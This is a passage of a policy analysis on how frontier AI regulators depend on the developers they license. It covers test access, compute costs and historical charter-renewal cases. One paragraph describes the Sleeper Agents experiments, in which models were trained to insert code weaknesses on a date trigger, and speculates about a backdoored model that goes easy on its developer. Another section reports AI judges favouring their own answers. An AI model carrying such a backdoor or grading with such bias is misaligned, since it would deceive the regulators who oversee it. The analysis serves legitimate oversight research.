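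Test results can depend heavily on which version of a model is tested. In 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It came second. When LMArena tested the version that the public could download, it ranked around thirtieth. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but many readers of the leaderboard missed it. A regulator would need some way to confirm that the model it tested was the one the developer went on to sell.

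Logs create a different problem, "information capture", which Von Knebel describes as a company either overwhelming its regulator with material or sharing only a favourable selection. A regulator that had never seen the full records would struggle to tell that the selection was favourable.

Developers also have good reasons to hold things back. A model without safeguards is dangerous if it leaks, and the Council on Foreign Relations paper predicts that a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Outsiders therefore can't treat every refusal as obstruction, which helps a developer that does want to obstruct.

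### What the developer learns from being tested

Queries to a closed model normally pass through computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. Unless a contract forbids the developer from looking at the regulator's queries and somebody checks that it complies, the developer can see which dangers the regulator worries about and where the model failed. The public wants the developer to fix those failures, but the developer could also train the model on the exact test questions, which would raise its score without fixing the problem.

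FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, shows how such an arrangement can look from outside. OpenAI paid for it, and the research group Epoch AI compiled it. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't learn about the funding until December 2024, and Epoch later said its contract had limited what it could disclose. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, with their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. Across two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the hidden problems (25%) and three of those OpenAI could see (11%). This is mild evidence that OpenAI did not train on the test, and the comparison would have been impossible if Epoch had shared all 48 problems.

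The people who write a regulator's tests may also have ties to a developer. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI (now called CAISSI). Scale keeps the data private so that models can't learn the answers in training. But Meta, which builds frontier models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. A licensing authority would want to make sure that Meta couldn't see the questions, though the stake alone doesn't show that it has.

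### What the tests cost

Epoch's more recent work gives an unusually clear idea of what a demanding test costs. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model got one attempt at each problem and had to write its proof in a language that software can check. Each attempt was limited to $300 of computing and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra's run cost roughly $20,000.

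Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with a larger budget, and it solved three further problems. All its attempts together cost over $220,000. CAISI has about $10 million a year, so about 45 such exercises would use up its entire budget, including the money for salaries. AISI's budget would cover about 400.

Many safety tests are much cheaper than this. Scale has run DualChem on about 30 models, and a model can answer 600 written questions at little cost. Tests are expensive when a model has to work alone for hours, as it would in a serious cyberattack. Developers are selling more and more models for long tasks that models do on their own.

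A tight budget can make a model look safer than it is. Every successful attempt at Astra's three extra problems cost more than $300, so a tester who stopped at that limit would have concluded that the model couldn't solve them. Luck matters too. Astra solved two of the three in only one attempt out of three. If a model has a one-in-three chance of success each time, a single attempt will miss the ability two times out of three, and a tester needs eight attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once:

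1 − (2/3)⁸ ≈ 0.96.

A developer that limited the regulator to one attempt per task, perhaps by claiming a shortage of chips, would probably get a more favorable safety report without falsifying anything. But more attempts don't always reveal more capability. Epoch made 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems and solved none of them.

The developer also sets the price of using its model. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when Epoch ran the test, so the software counted spending at an older model's rates. Astra cost about twice as much, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 used $545 to $572. If a developer doubled its prices for reasons unrelated to the regulator, a regulator with a fixed budget could have to cut half its tests.

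Free use would solve that problem but create a worse one. Laffont and Tirole's λ, the extra cost of giving the agency $1 of benefit, may even be negative for computing. If a developer with spare capacity can provide $1 of use for 40 cents, λ is −0.6. With $380 million at stake, as in the earlier example, the reward needed to keep the agency honest would rise from $190 million to $950 million. This calculation exaggerates the danger, because officials don't value their agency's computing budget as they value their own money, but it does suggest that providing computing is an unusually cheap way for a developer to benefit its regulator.

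### The terms on which AISI and CAISI get access

Both institutes get access because developers agree to give it. CAISI's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying they continue under updated memoranda of understanding. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reports more than 40 evaluations so far, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

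This is a respectable record for a voluntary scheme, since developers often provide things they could easily refuse, including the versions they have most reason to protect. But NIST's announcement mentions no minimum period of access, no guaranteed number of queries and no consequence for a developer that declines. It also describes the improvements developers make after testing as voluntary.

The voluntary reviews under the June 2026 executive order are a parallel route. They can last up to 30 days but may be shorter, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified test of their cyber abilities (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

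The government therefore imposes confidentiality too, in addition to the companies' non-disclosure agreements. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and others went to Washington in August to review a draft of the unpublished framework, so the companies under review know more about the rules than the public does. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and that officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. If CAISI softened a finding to keep a developer's cooperation, outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

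AISI also faces the difficulty that the developers it most needs are American. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies". The account rests largely on unnamed sources, and neither company had confirmed it when Kelly wrote.

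If the report is right, AISI lost its early access without having quarrelled with either developer. It could presumably still test the public versions as an ordinary customer, but only with the safeguards in place and only after release, when a finding can less easily change what the developer does. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (Longpre et al., 2024) also points out that developers' terms of service often forbid the attacks that safety researchers need to try, and that a researcher who tries them can lose the account.

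Private evaluators can sometimes get more access than a government is known to get. In November 2026 OpenAI reached agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they may receive, including source code, training data, monitoring systems, saved copies of models and conversations with the engineers responsible. This is close to everything in the table above. But OpenAI chose the evaluators, and according to the Associated Press article, developers can limit or end such access. Developers can also control what evaluators publish. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text.

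Access looks more like a right in the European Union, where the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a provider that refuses. The American government also has more power in practice than its voluntary framework implies. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report that OpenAI and Anthropic would need the government to approve the lists of partners who may use their most powerful cyber models, although a White House official denied that the government approves releases. A developer that had just seen the government block Anthropic's models would hesitate to refuse CAISI access. But that pressure comes from the White House, so CAISI can't count on it in a dispute the White House doesn't care about.

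### When the regulator works on a licensee's models

Governments have adopted developers' products quickly, partly because they were nearly free. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to American federal agencies for $1 for a year. Google then charged 47 cents per agency, and xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months. The British government signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 to explore using their models in public services. The department that signed them also houses AISI, which tests those companies' models.

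In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration launched Elsa, an assistant reportedly built on Anthropic's Claude, to help staff summarise reports of side effects, review trial protocols and choose factories to inspect. The agency said the model did not train on companies' submissions. CNN reported the following month that some employees had seen Elsa invent studies, so they had to check its work. These complaints were about accuracy, not favouritism. Anthropic had no licence at stake because the FDA doesn't regulate AI developers as such, whereas an AI regulator that adopted a similar assistant would be buying from a company it licensed.

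Changing supplier would cost a regulator more in staff time than in subscription fees. Suppose a regulator has built 40 routine tasks around Tarn's model, such as sorting incident reports, and a specialist needs three weeks to adapt each task to another model and check the results. At $8,000 a week, those 120 weeks of work would cost $960,000, nearly a tenth of CAISI's budget, and would take ten specialists about three months. These figures are guesses, but a regulator could estimate its own before signing a contract, and could reduce the cost of switching by testing a second model from the start.

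The supplier can also force a regulator to change models without meaning any harm. Developers regularly retire old models, and Anthropic's policy is to give customers at least 60 days' notice. But a regulator that had moved its work to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would have lost access overnight in June 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Commerce Department.

Another dispute was over the supplier's terms. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. By early May the White House was developing guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and adopt Anthropic's new models, according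 to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

Anthropic could set conditions because the Defense Department wanted its models, and the government could punish the company by taking away its federal business. The president gave the department six months to phase out the products, which gives a rough idea of how long a heavy user needs to stop using them. The department was only a customer, though. An agency that also licensed the company would have more ways to punish it and more to lose from a dispute.

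### Confidential files on a licensee's computers

A regulator of frontier AI would hold its licensees' most valuable secrets, including security plans, test results and designs for unreleased models. If its staff used Tarn's model to summarise a rival's application, the rival's secrets would pass through a service that Tarn controls. A draft decision on renewing Tarn's own licence would also pass through that service if they used the model to work on it.

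Business contracts usually forbid the supplier to train on a customer's files, and a government can have the model run in a separate data centre where the developer's staff can't read anything. These protections are probably adequate if everyone uses the approved system, but people don't always do so. Politico reported in January 2026 that the acting head of CISA, the American cyber-security agency, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. No developer is known to have read a regulator's files to learn about a rival or about its own licence, but a rival that feared this might still tell the regulator less.

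A deliberately corrupted model is more speculative still. In the "Sleeper Agents" experiments of 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A developer could in principle train a model to go easy on documents about itself in the same way. No one has caught a developer doing this, and the scandal would probably do a developer more harm than most licence renewals are worth. The experiments mainly show that a regulator couldn't rule out such tampering by asking the model a few questions.

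### Models that grade their own work

A subtler bias requires no bad intent. Evaluators often use one model to grade another's answers because human graders are slow and expensive. "Play Favorites" (2025), by Evangelia Spiliopoulou and colleagues, compared nine models' grades with those of human experts on more than 5,000 answers. Some models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, systematically scored their own answers higher than the experts' judgements justified. They also favoured answers from other models in the same family.

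A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues tested this in "Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?" (2025), using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, which have checkable answers. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified. But when a strong model was wrong, it was often especially unlikely to prefer another model's correct answer. Making the model reason at length before grading reduced the problem.

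This matters for licensing because developers increasingly write with their own models. If Tarn drafted its incident reports with its model and the regulator graded every developer's reports with the same model, Tarn might get slightly better marks than its rivals. A small bias could change the outcome of a borderline renewal but would rarely affect others. Nobody appears to have measured the bias on regulatory documents, and the models in both studies are now old.

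Shared blind spots seem more serious. Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models in "Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The questions had four options, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the most accurate models also made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

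Suppose Tarn checks its safety report with its own model and misses 10% of the serious problems. If the regulator's check also misses 10%, but its mistakes are unrelated to Tarn's, only 1% of the problems get past both. If the regulator uses Tarn's model and misses 60% of what Tarn missed, 6% get past both. Using a rival's model would let fewer problems through than using Tarn's, but probably more than 1%. The regulator would still need people to read a sample of the documents.

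The bias can also favour models that merely resemble the judge. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in "Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" (2025) that model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for differences in ability. A regulator that graded everyone with Tarn's model might therefore be unfair to a developer with an unusual model.

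### What happened when banks supplied the risk models

The best evidence on relying on a regulated firm's models comes from banking, where the models were statistical formulas, not chatbots. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' capital, which absorbs losses. Under the international Basel II rules, large banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate let the bank hold less capital, which usually made the loan more profitable. Supervisors had to approve the models, but they relied on the banks to build them.

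In "The Limits of Model-Based Regulation", Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks' move to their own risk models. The banks moved one group of loans at a time, so a bank could have some loans under its own model while others remained under a standard formula until approval. According to the summary in Leitner and Yilmaz (2017), *Regulating a Model*, the banks estimated lower default probabilities for the loans under their own models, yet more of those borrowers defaulted. In the 2014 version of Behn, Haselmann and Vig's paper, the estimates were between half a percentage point and one percentage point below actual default rates.

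The banks also charged higher interest on these loans. This is the most damaging finding, because it suggests that their loan officers knew about the risk the models had understated. The version published in 2022 adds that banks understated risk more when they gained more by it. Matthew Plosser and João Santos found a similar pattern in American data. They compared different banks' risk estimates for the same shared loan, and the banks with less capital reported lower risk.

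These banks had more discretion and knowledge than their supervisors and used both in their own favour, without needing to corrupt an official. A frontier developer that ran the safety tests for its own licence renewal would have the same opportunity. It would also be harder to catch, because thousands of borrowers default every year, whereas the AI disasters regulators most want to prevent may never have happened before. An AI regulator could still look for evidence similar to the banks' interest rates, for example by comparing what a developer wrote in its licence application with what it told its insurers or how tightly it restricted the model inside the company.

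Demanding to see every test a developer runs can backfire for a regulator, as Leitner and Yilmaz show with an example from banking. A bank wants to invest $1 in a project whose prospects depend on four equally likely conditions. The project is worth having in only one of them, but the bank's shareholders would also gain in one of the bad conditions because its lenders would bear most of the loss. The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the condition exactly, or a crude one that detects only the worst condition.

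If the regulator sees everything, the bank builds only the crude model. The regulator then has to allow the project in three of the four conditions, because the project is worthwhile on average across those three, and society gains 5 cents per dollar. If the bank can keep a detailed model private, it also avoids one of the remaining bad conditions out of self-interest, and society gains 10 cents. Society would gain 15 cents if the regulator had full information and used it. Similarly, a developer that had to hand over every alarming result might stop looking for such results.

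The example assumes that the regulator can't produce any information itself and can't require the bank to build the detailed model. An AI licence could require particular tests, and a regulator with its own testers could run some of them. The result also reverses when the bank has less debt, because the detailed model is then worth building even if the regulator sees it. Similarly, developers may still run tests that they need for commercial reasons, such as how well a model writes code, even if the regulator sees the results. They have less reason of their own to test for rare catastrophes, so the regulator probably can't rely on them to do it.

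Bank regulators eventually limited how far banks could lower their capital requirements by using their own models. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the international banking rules, agreed that a bank using its own models could not report risk-weighted assets, the total that determines how much capital it needs, below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. If the formula gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $50 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. An AI regulator could similarly limit how far a developer's own tests can outweigh independent ones. But it has no standard formula for the risk of a frontier model, and it would have to develop one with people and computers that the developer didn't supply.

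## When the firm seeking renewal is also the supplier

When a developer supplies its regulator's tests, the regulator learns less about the developer and loses more by refusing to renew its licence. Either problem may be manageable alone, but together they can lead even a conscientious regulator to renew licences that it should refuse.

### A renewal decision in numbers

Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that Tarn, the hypothetical developer in the earlier examples, is unsafe. Renewing an unsafe developer's licence does harm of 100, in arbitrary units, and renewing a safe one does none. Refusal costs the public 10, because customers lose services they value. It also costs the regulator K, its replacement cost, because Tarn stops supplying it. If p is the chance that Tarn is unsafe once the test results are in, the regulator refuses when

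100p > 10 + K.

These numbers are invented. They illustrate how the two problems combine and say nothing about how dangerous any real developer is.

The tests never fail a safe developer, but they miss some unsafe ones. Imagine 100 developers like Tarn, 80 safe and 20 unsafe. Independent tests that catch 80% of the unsafe ones would fail 16 developers and pass 84, including 4 unsafe ones, so the chance that a developer that passes is unsafe is 4 in 84, or about 0.05. Tests that depend on Tarn's help might catch only 50%, perhaps because Tarn provides a weaker version of its model or limits the number of attempts. They would pass 90 developers, including 10 unsafe ones, which raises the chance to about 0.11.

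With no replacement cost, the regulator refuses when p is above 0.10. With a replacement cost of 15, it refuses only when p is above 0.25.

| Tests | Replacement cost | Chance unsafe after a clean result | Refusal threshold | Decision after a clean result | Unsafe developers renewed, of 20 | Average cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Renew | 4 | 5.6 |
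| Independent | 15 | 0.05 | 0.25 | Renew | 4 | 8.0 |
| Supplied | 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 | Refuse | 0 | 10.0 |
| Supplied | 15 | 0.11 | 0.25 | Renew | 10 | 12.5 |

The average cost includes the harm from unsafe developers, the public cost of refusals and the regulator's replacement cost.

With weak tests alone, the regulator can't tell the 10 unsafe developers from the 80 safe ones, so it refuses to renew any of them. In practice it would probably order more tests or offer a short extension, but it would not simply renew. The replacement cost alone changes no decisions, because the regulator has little doubt about a developer that passes good tests. When both problems are present, the regulator renews half of the unsafe developers, two and a half times as many as with independent tests.

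Unlike in Laffont and Tirole's model, nobody in this example hides a test result or takes a favour. The regulator still refuses any developer that fails a test, because p is then 1 and the harm of 100 exceeds the loss of 25 from refusal. It would renew a developer it knew to be unsafe only if the replacement cost were above 90. Dependence therefore causes harm when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is for AI models.

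With a threshold of 0.25, the regulator would renew Tarn's licence even without testing, because the starting probability of 0.20 is already below the threshold. The clean result doesn't change the decision, although the regulator can truthfully tell the public that Tarn passed.

Whether the regulator has made a mistake depends on what the 15 consists of. If losing Tarn's computers would leave three other developers untested, the loss is real, and the public would lose 25 from a refusal that avoids an expected harm of 11, so renewal is the better choice. If the 15 is mostly the managers' wish to avoid a difficult year, the public would be better off with a refusal. But a real loss of just over 1 would be enough to justify renewal in this example.

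In the worst case, the average cost is 12.5. Better tests would lower it to 8.0, while removing the replacement cost would lower it only to 10.0. A regulator with these numbers and money for one improvement should spend it on its own tests. Doing both would lower the average cost to 5.6.

An unsafe developer has a 20% chance of renewal when the tests are independent and a 50% chance when it supplies them and is costly to replace. If renewal is worth $7.6 billion, as in the earlier calculation, the difference is worth about $2.3 billion. A safe developer also has reason to become costly to replace, because a regulator with weak tests and no replacement cost would refuse to renew its licence despite a clean result. An offer of help is therefore not a sign that the developer is unsafe.

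### When the developer's record is better or worse

The starting probability of 20% matters a great deal. With supplied tests, the regulator's decision after a clean result changes as follows:

| Chance unsafe before testing | After a clean result | No replacement cost | Replacement cost of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | Renew | Renew |
| 20% | 0.11 | Refuse | Renew |
| 30% | 0.18 | Refuse | Renew |
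| 50% | 0.33 | Refuse | Refuse |

The replacement cost changes the outcome only when the starting probability is between about 18% and 40%. Dependence therefore helps a developer with a middling record, such as one that reported three incidents late. It makes no difference to a developer whose record is so good that it would be renewed anyway, or so bad that it would lose its licence anyway.

This makes the effect hard to find in real data. If most licensees are good, most renewals will be correct whether or not the regulator depends on them, so a high renewal rate can't show whether dependence influenced the decisions. Cases where the government's need for the firm changed over time are more useful, and three are well documented.

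### The Bank of England

The Bank of England began in 1694 as a private company that lent the government £1.2 million at 8% for a war against France. In return, its shareholders got a charter to run a bank. The charter was guaranteed for only 11 years, after which the government could repay the loan and dissolve the Bank at a year's notice. Broz and Grossman (2004), in *Paying for privilege*, studied the nine renewals between then and 1844. Many included new money for the state:

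| Renewal | Years left on the old charter | What the state received | What happened to the Bank's privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1708 | 1 | £400,000 loan, interest-free | No other firm of more than six people could issue banknotes |
| 1742 | 0 | £1.6 million loan, interest-free | Parliament confirmed them |
| 1764 | 0 | £110,000 fee and a £1 million loan at 3% | Parliament confirmed them |
| 1781 | 5 | £2 million loan at 3% | Parliament confirmed them |
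| 1800 | 12 | £3 million loan, interest-free for six years | Parliament confirmed them |
| 1833 | 0 | No new loan; the state repaid a quarter of its debt to the Bank | Parliament allowed rival joint-stock deposit banks in London |

According to Broz and Grossman, refusing renewal would have been expensive for the government in three ways. It would have had to repay the loan, it would have lost the Bank's help in raising money, and investors in any replacement might have demanded a higher return because they had seen what happened to the Bank. Together, these costs correspond fairly exactly to K.

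The timing of the renewals suggests that this mattered. A deficit larger by one percentage point of the total budget (revenue and spending combined) made a new charter about 6.6% more likely in a given year. Renewals that came more than ten years early followed especially sharp rises in the deficit. These estimates are rough because there were only nine renewals to study, but they fit the parliamentary record.

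A government that renews a charter when it is short of money can give up better terms, as the debate of 1781 shows. Britain was fighting the American war, and the prime minister, Lord North, wanted the Bank's £2 million to pay off expensive navy debt. He put the public's gain from renewal at £300,000 to £500,000. George Savile, the member for Yorkshire, replied that the government was selling a monopoly worth several millions for £150,000, and that it could get better terms by waiting for peace, since the old charter had five years to run. Savile lost the vote by 109 to 30.

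The state also used its power over the Bank. A new charter was about 13% more likely when the Bank's share price had risen by 1% over the previous year. Broz and Grossman interpret this as evidence that the government saw the monopoly had become more valuable and sought a larger share. The share price was a useful check because it didn't come from the Bank, whereas the Bank's own governor was among those who explained its profits to Parliament in the 1781 debate.

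The Bank's position weakened once the government could borrow elsewhere. Markets for government bonds and annuities grew during the eighteenth century, and after a banking crisis in 1825 Parliament began to cut back the monopoly. Broz and Grossman cautiously suggest that the new sources of funds made Parliament willing to do so. The calculation would predict this if K fell. But K had not fallen to zero, because by then the Bank was acting as the country's central bank. *Not an ordinary bank but a great engine of state* (O'Brien and Palma, 2023) describes a symbiotic relationship between the Bank and the state that grew stronger after 1793.

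The comparison with an AI regulator fails in an important respect. Parliament was openly selling the charter to raise money, not assessing whether the Bank was safe, so a cheap loan was a legitimate part of the price. An AI regulator that granted renewal in return for computing power would be selling a decision it is supposed to make on other grounds. Parliament could also change the Bank's rights by passing a law, which a specialist agency can't do.

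### The East India Company

The East India Company had a monopoly of English trade with Asia from 1600, and in return it provided loans, customs duties and, later, an army. *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* (Bogart 2017) follows the monopoly until it ended. The Company is a better test case than the Bank because the Company sometimes lost.

The East India Company first lost its exclusive right to the trade in the late 1690s, when the government needed money for another war with France. The Company offered to lend £500,000 at 4%. A rival syndicate offered £2 million at 8% in exchange for the exclusive right, and the government accepted. Money was only part of the reason, because the syndicate also had better connections to the Whigs, the party then in power. But the Company's loans gave it little protection once someone else would lend more. It recovered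 by merging with the syndicate's new company, and in 1709 the merged company lent the government another £1.2 million without interest.

A rival could also help the government even if its bid failed. In 1730 a group of merchants offered to take over the government's £3.2 million debt to the Company at a lower rate of interest, in return for control of the trade. The House of Commons rejected the plan by 223 votes to 138, but the Company then had to pay £200,000 and accept a lower interest rate to keep its monopoly.

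By 1781 no rival could have replaced the East India Company. It governed Bengal and paid for the army that defended British India against France. Lord North first asked for a loan of £2 million in return for renewal, then for £1.4 million, and threatened to end the charter when the Company refused. He settled for a share of large dividends and a single payment of £400,000, which the Company didn't pay in full. The 1793 renewal required it to pay £500,000 a year once it had paid its shareholders a 10% dividend, but it left most of this unpaid. Bogart attributes the Company's success largely to its role in defence and its strength in Parliament, where more than 60 members represented its interests in the 1780s.

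In 1813 Parliament ended the East India Company's monopoly of trade with India but kept its monopoly of trade with China for another twenty years. Customs duties on the Company's tea, which came from China, provided about 4.5% of government revenue in 1810. Duties on its other goods, mostly Indian, had fallen from 2.9% of revenue in 1799 to 0.2%. The government therefore kept the monopoly only on the trade it still needed for revenue.

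Other explanations are also plausible. Manufacturers in Manchester and Liverpool wanted to sell to India, and opponents of the monopoly sent Parliament 130 petitions. Ministers had come to believe in free trade. Chance played a part when an assassin killed the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, in May 1812. Just before his death, 57% of the Company's members of Parliament supported the government, but only 28% did after the election that autumn. One can't separate these causes with a single case, although free-trade ideas alone would not explain why the China monopoly survived.

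The state renewed the Company's charter for twenty years in 1813 and again in 1833. According to CAPASIA, a history project, the Company had to give up a great deal for each extension, and in 1833 it lost its remaining commercial business. Because the state could remove one privilege at a time and keep the services it still needed, it never had to choose between full renewal and abolition, which made refusing much easier. An AI regulator could similarly renew Tarn's permission to sell existing models but not its permission to train larger ones.

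The Company also had advantages that no AI developer has at present. It governed millions of people, and dozens of members of Parliament represented its interests when its charter came up for renewal. It would have had some of its success even if it had supplied the state with nothing. As with the Bank, the government was bargaining over money and defence and had no safety test to apply.

### Verisign and the .com domain

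Verisign runs .com, the largest group of internet addresses, under a contract with ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system. It pays ICANN fees for .com and also does a job that the whole system relies on. This case is closer to an AI regulator's position than those of the two chartered companies, because ICANN is a specialist body that oversees a technology company.

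Verisign takes in far more from .com than ICANN does. According to ICANN's board paper *Renewal of .COM Registry Agreement 2024* (2024), .com had 156.7 million names and provided about $38 million of ICANN's funding in its 2024 financial year, 44% of what ICANN received from all the companies that run such domains. Verisign charged $10.26 a year for each name at wholesale. At that price, those names would bring in about $1.6 billion a year, roughly 40 times what ICANN received from .com.

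Providing 44% of ICANN's income probably gives Verisign less power than one might expect. ICANN's *COM Registry Agreement* (2024) sets the main fee at 25 cents per name per year. If another company took over .com on the same terms, it would pay the same fee for the same names, so ICANN would lose little income by replacing Verisign. The Standards Body that Hassabis proposed, by contrast, would lose a quarter of its income if one of four equal contributors left.

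Verisign's work on the root zone is harder to replace. The root zone is the master list of top-level domains, such as .com and .org, and the servers that handle them. Murphy (2024) explains in *Verisign gets eight more years running the root* that Verisign updates and publishes the list on ICANN's instructions, and that it and its predecessors have managed the root since 1993. Verisign (2024) said that navigating the internet would be impossible without the signing and daily publication of the list. As the supplier, Verisign has an interest in saying this, but nobody would want to test the claim by interrupting the work.

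In 2016, ICANN and Verisign extended the .com contract, which had two years left, to 2024 so that it would end at the same time as Verisign's new root-zone contract (CircleID, *ICANN to Extend Verisign Dot Com Registry for Another Six Years*, 2016; Domain Name Wire). ICANN said the purpose was to make the root zone more secure and stable, and there is no evidence that Verisign threatened anything. But Verisign kept its most valuable contract for six more years partly because of the service it supplied, and no one decided separately whether it should.

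ICANN renewed Verisign's root-zone contract for eight years in October 2024 and its .com contract for six years a few weeks later. ICANN's *First Amendment to the Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* (2024) makes Verisign responsible for writing the plans for handing the root-zone work to someone else. Verisign must consider ICANN's suggestions in good faith but has sole discretion over updates, and ICANN can read the full plans at Verisign's offices or another agreed place. ICANN therefore has a plan for replacing its supplier, which many customers lack, but it relies on Verisign to keep the plan realistic.

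The .com contract makes it easier for ICANN to replace Verisign. Before any dispute begins, Verisign has to deposit its registration data with an outside agent or on a mirror site, in a form that would let a successor take over.

However, ICANN can hardly refuse renewal, because the contract guarantees it unless an arbitrator or court finds a fundamental breach and Verisign then fails to comply with the ruling. ICANN concluded in 2024 that there had been no serious breach and that Verisign was entitled to another term. Some commenters wanted ICANN to invite other bids. TurnCommerce's *Public Comment on the Proposed Renewal of the Registry Agreement for .Com* (2024) reported that Verisign had cut its fee for .net names from $6.00 to $3.50 to win that contract in competitive bidding. TurnCommerce is in the domain-name business and would like cheaper names, but if the figures are right, competition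 was worth a lot to customers.

Dependence doesn't explain the whole outcome. Verisign reports no interruption to .com in more than 27 years, so its p in the calculation is very low, and a regulator with no replacement cost would probably renew too. The complaint is mainly about price. Murphy (2024), in *Verisign has much to be thankful for as .com contract renewed*, notes that Verisign may raise its price by 7% in four of the six years, which would take it to about $13.45. ICANN says it is not a price regulator and follows limits set by the US Commerce Department. The department is not funded by .com fees, so its leniency must have another cause.

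ICANN also got some improvements even though it had no real power to refuse. Verisign agreed to act against names used for fraud and malware and to report serious security incidents within 72 hours. ICANN says no other company running such a domain had that reporting duty at the time. An AI regulator might also get useful concessions from a developer that wanted good relations, but it couldn't count on them when the developer strongly disagreed.

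The comparison is weakest on the renewal decision, because Verisign's contract is renewed by default and a fixed-term licence would not be. ICANN is also a private organisation that enforces contracts and does not have to judge whether .com might cause a disaster.

### When supply helps the regulator

Defenders of these arrangements can argue that supply makes a regulator better informed and gives it influence over the firm. The information argument sometimes holds even in the calculation. Suppose the regulator's own tests would catch only 20% of unsafe developers, and politicians would not let it refuse a developer that had passed. It would renew 16 of the 20 unsafe developers, at an average cost of 16.4. With Tarn's help it would catch half of the 20, and the average cost would fall to 12.5 despite the replacement cost of 15. Accepting help would be sensible until the regulator could build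 something better.

The firm's help would have to be extremely good to justify giving up strong independent tests. With a replacement cost of 15, supplied tests would need to catch more than 96% of unsafe developers to match independent tests that catch 80%. Accepting the firm's help therefore makes most sense for a new agency that knows little, and less sense as the agency learns.

The supplier also has something to lose. Broz and Grossman describe the Bank and the government as "mutual hostages". The Bank needed its privileges as much as the government needed loans, and this kept both to their agreement. A developer with billions of dollars at stake would likewise think carefully before taking computers away from the agency that licenses it. The regulator might also get quicker answers and better access from a developer it already worked with every day.

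In past cases, renewal gave the government leverage over a firm when the government could manage without it. The British state got more from the East India Company when rival merchants were waiting to take the Company's place than when it alone was defending India, and Parliament loosened the Bank of England's monopoly after other lenders had appeared. The threat to refuse renewal has to be believable, and a supplier will know better than most people whether it is.

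The regulator also needs to judge the firm from evidence that the firm doesn't control. The Bank's share price served this purpose. An AI regulator might use incident reports from customers or tests by its own staff, but it would struggle to judge the developer if those came from the developer as well.

Finally, it matters what the regulator asks for. Parliament wanted money and used its influence to get it, so the bargain served its purpose, at least for the Treasury. An AI regulator should use its influence to get safer conduct. If it asks for more free computing power instead, it becomes more dependent on the firm each time it succeeds.

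For frontier AI, these conditions are easiest to meet for computing power, harder for staff and hardest for access to unreleased models. If Tarn's regulator negotiated well and obtained enough extra computing power and access to double its replacement cost to 30, its refusal threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.40. It would then renew a developer that still had a one-in-three chance of being unsafe after passing its tests, whereas previously it would have refused.

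## Separating the regulator's resources from the licensee

A government can make a regulator less dependent on the firms it licenses by getting the regulator's money, staff and equipment elsewhere, or by making the firms supply them on terms the firms can't change. It can also give some of the regulator's functions to another body. These measures have different effects, though people tend to call them all independence. Some lower the cost of replacing what Tarn, the hypothetical developer, supplies if the regulator refuses Tarn. Others help the regulator find out whether Tarn is safe, or stop individual officials from gaining by being lenient.

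| Measure | Lowers replacement cost? | Improves information? | Removes a personal incentive? |
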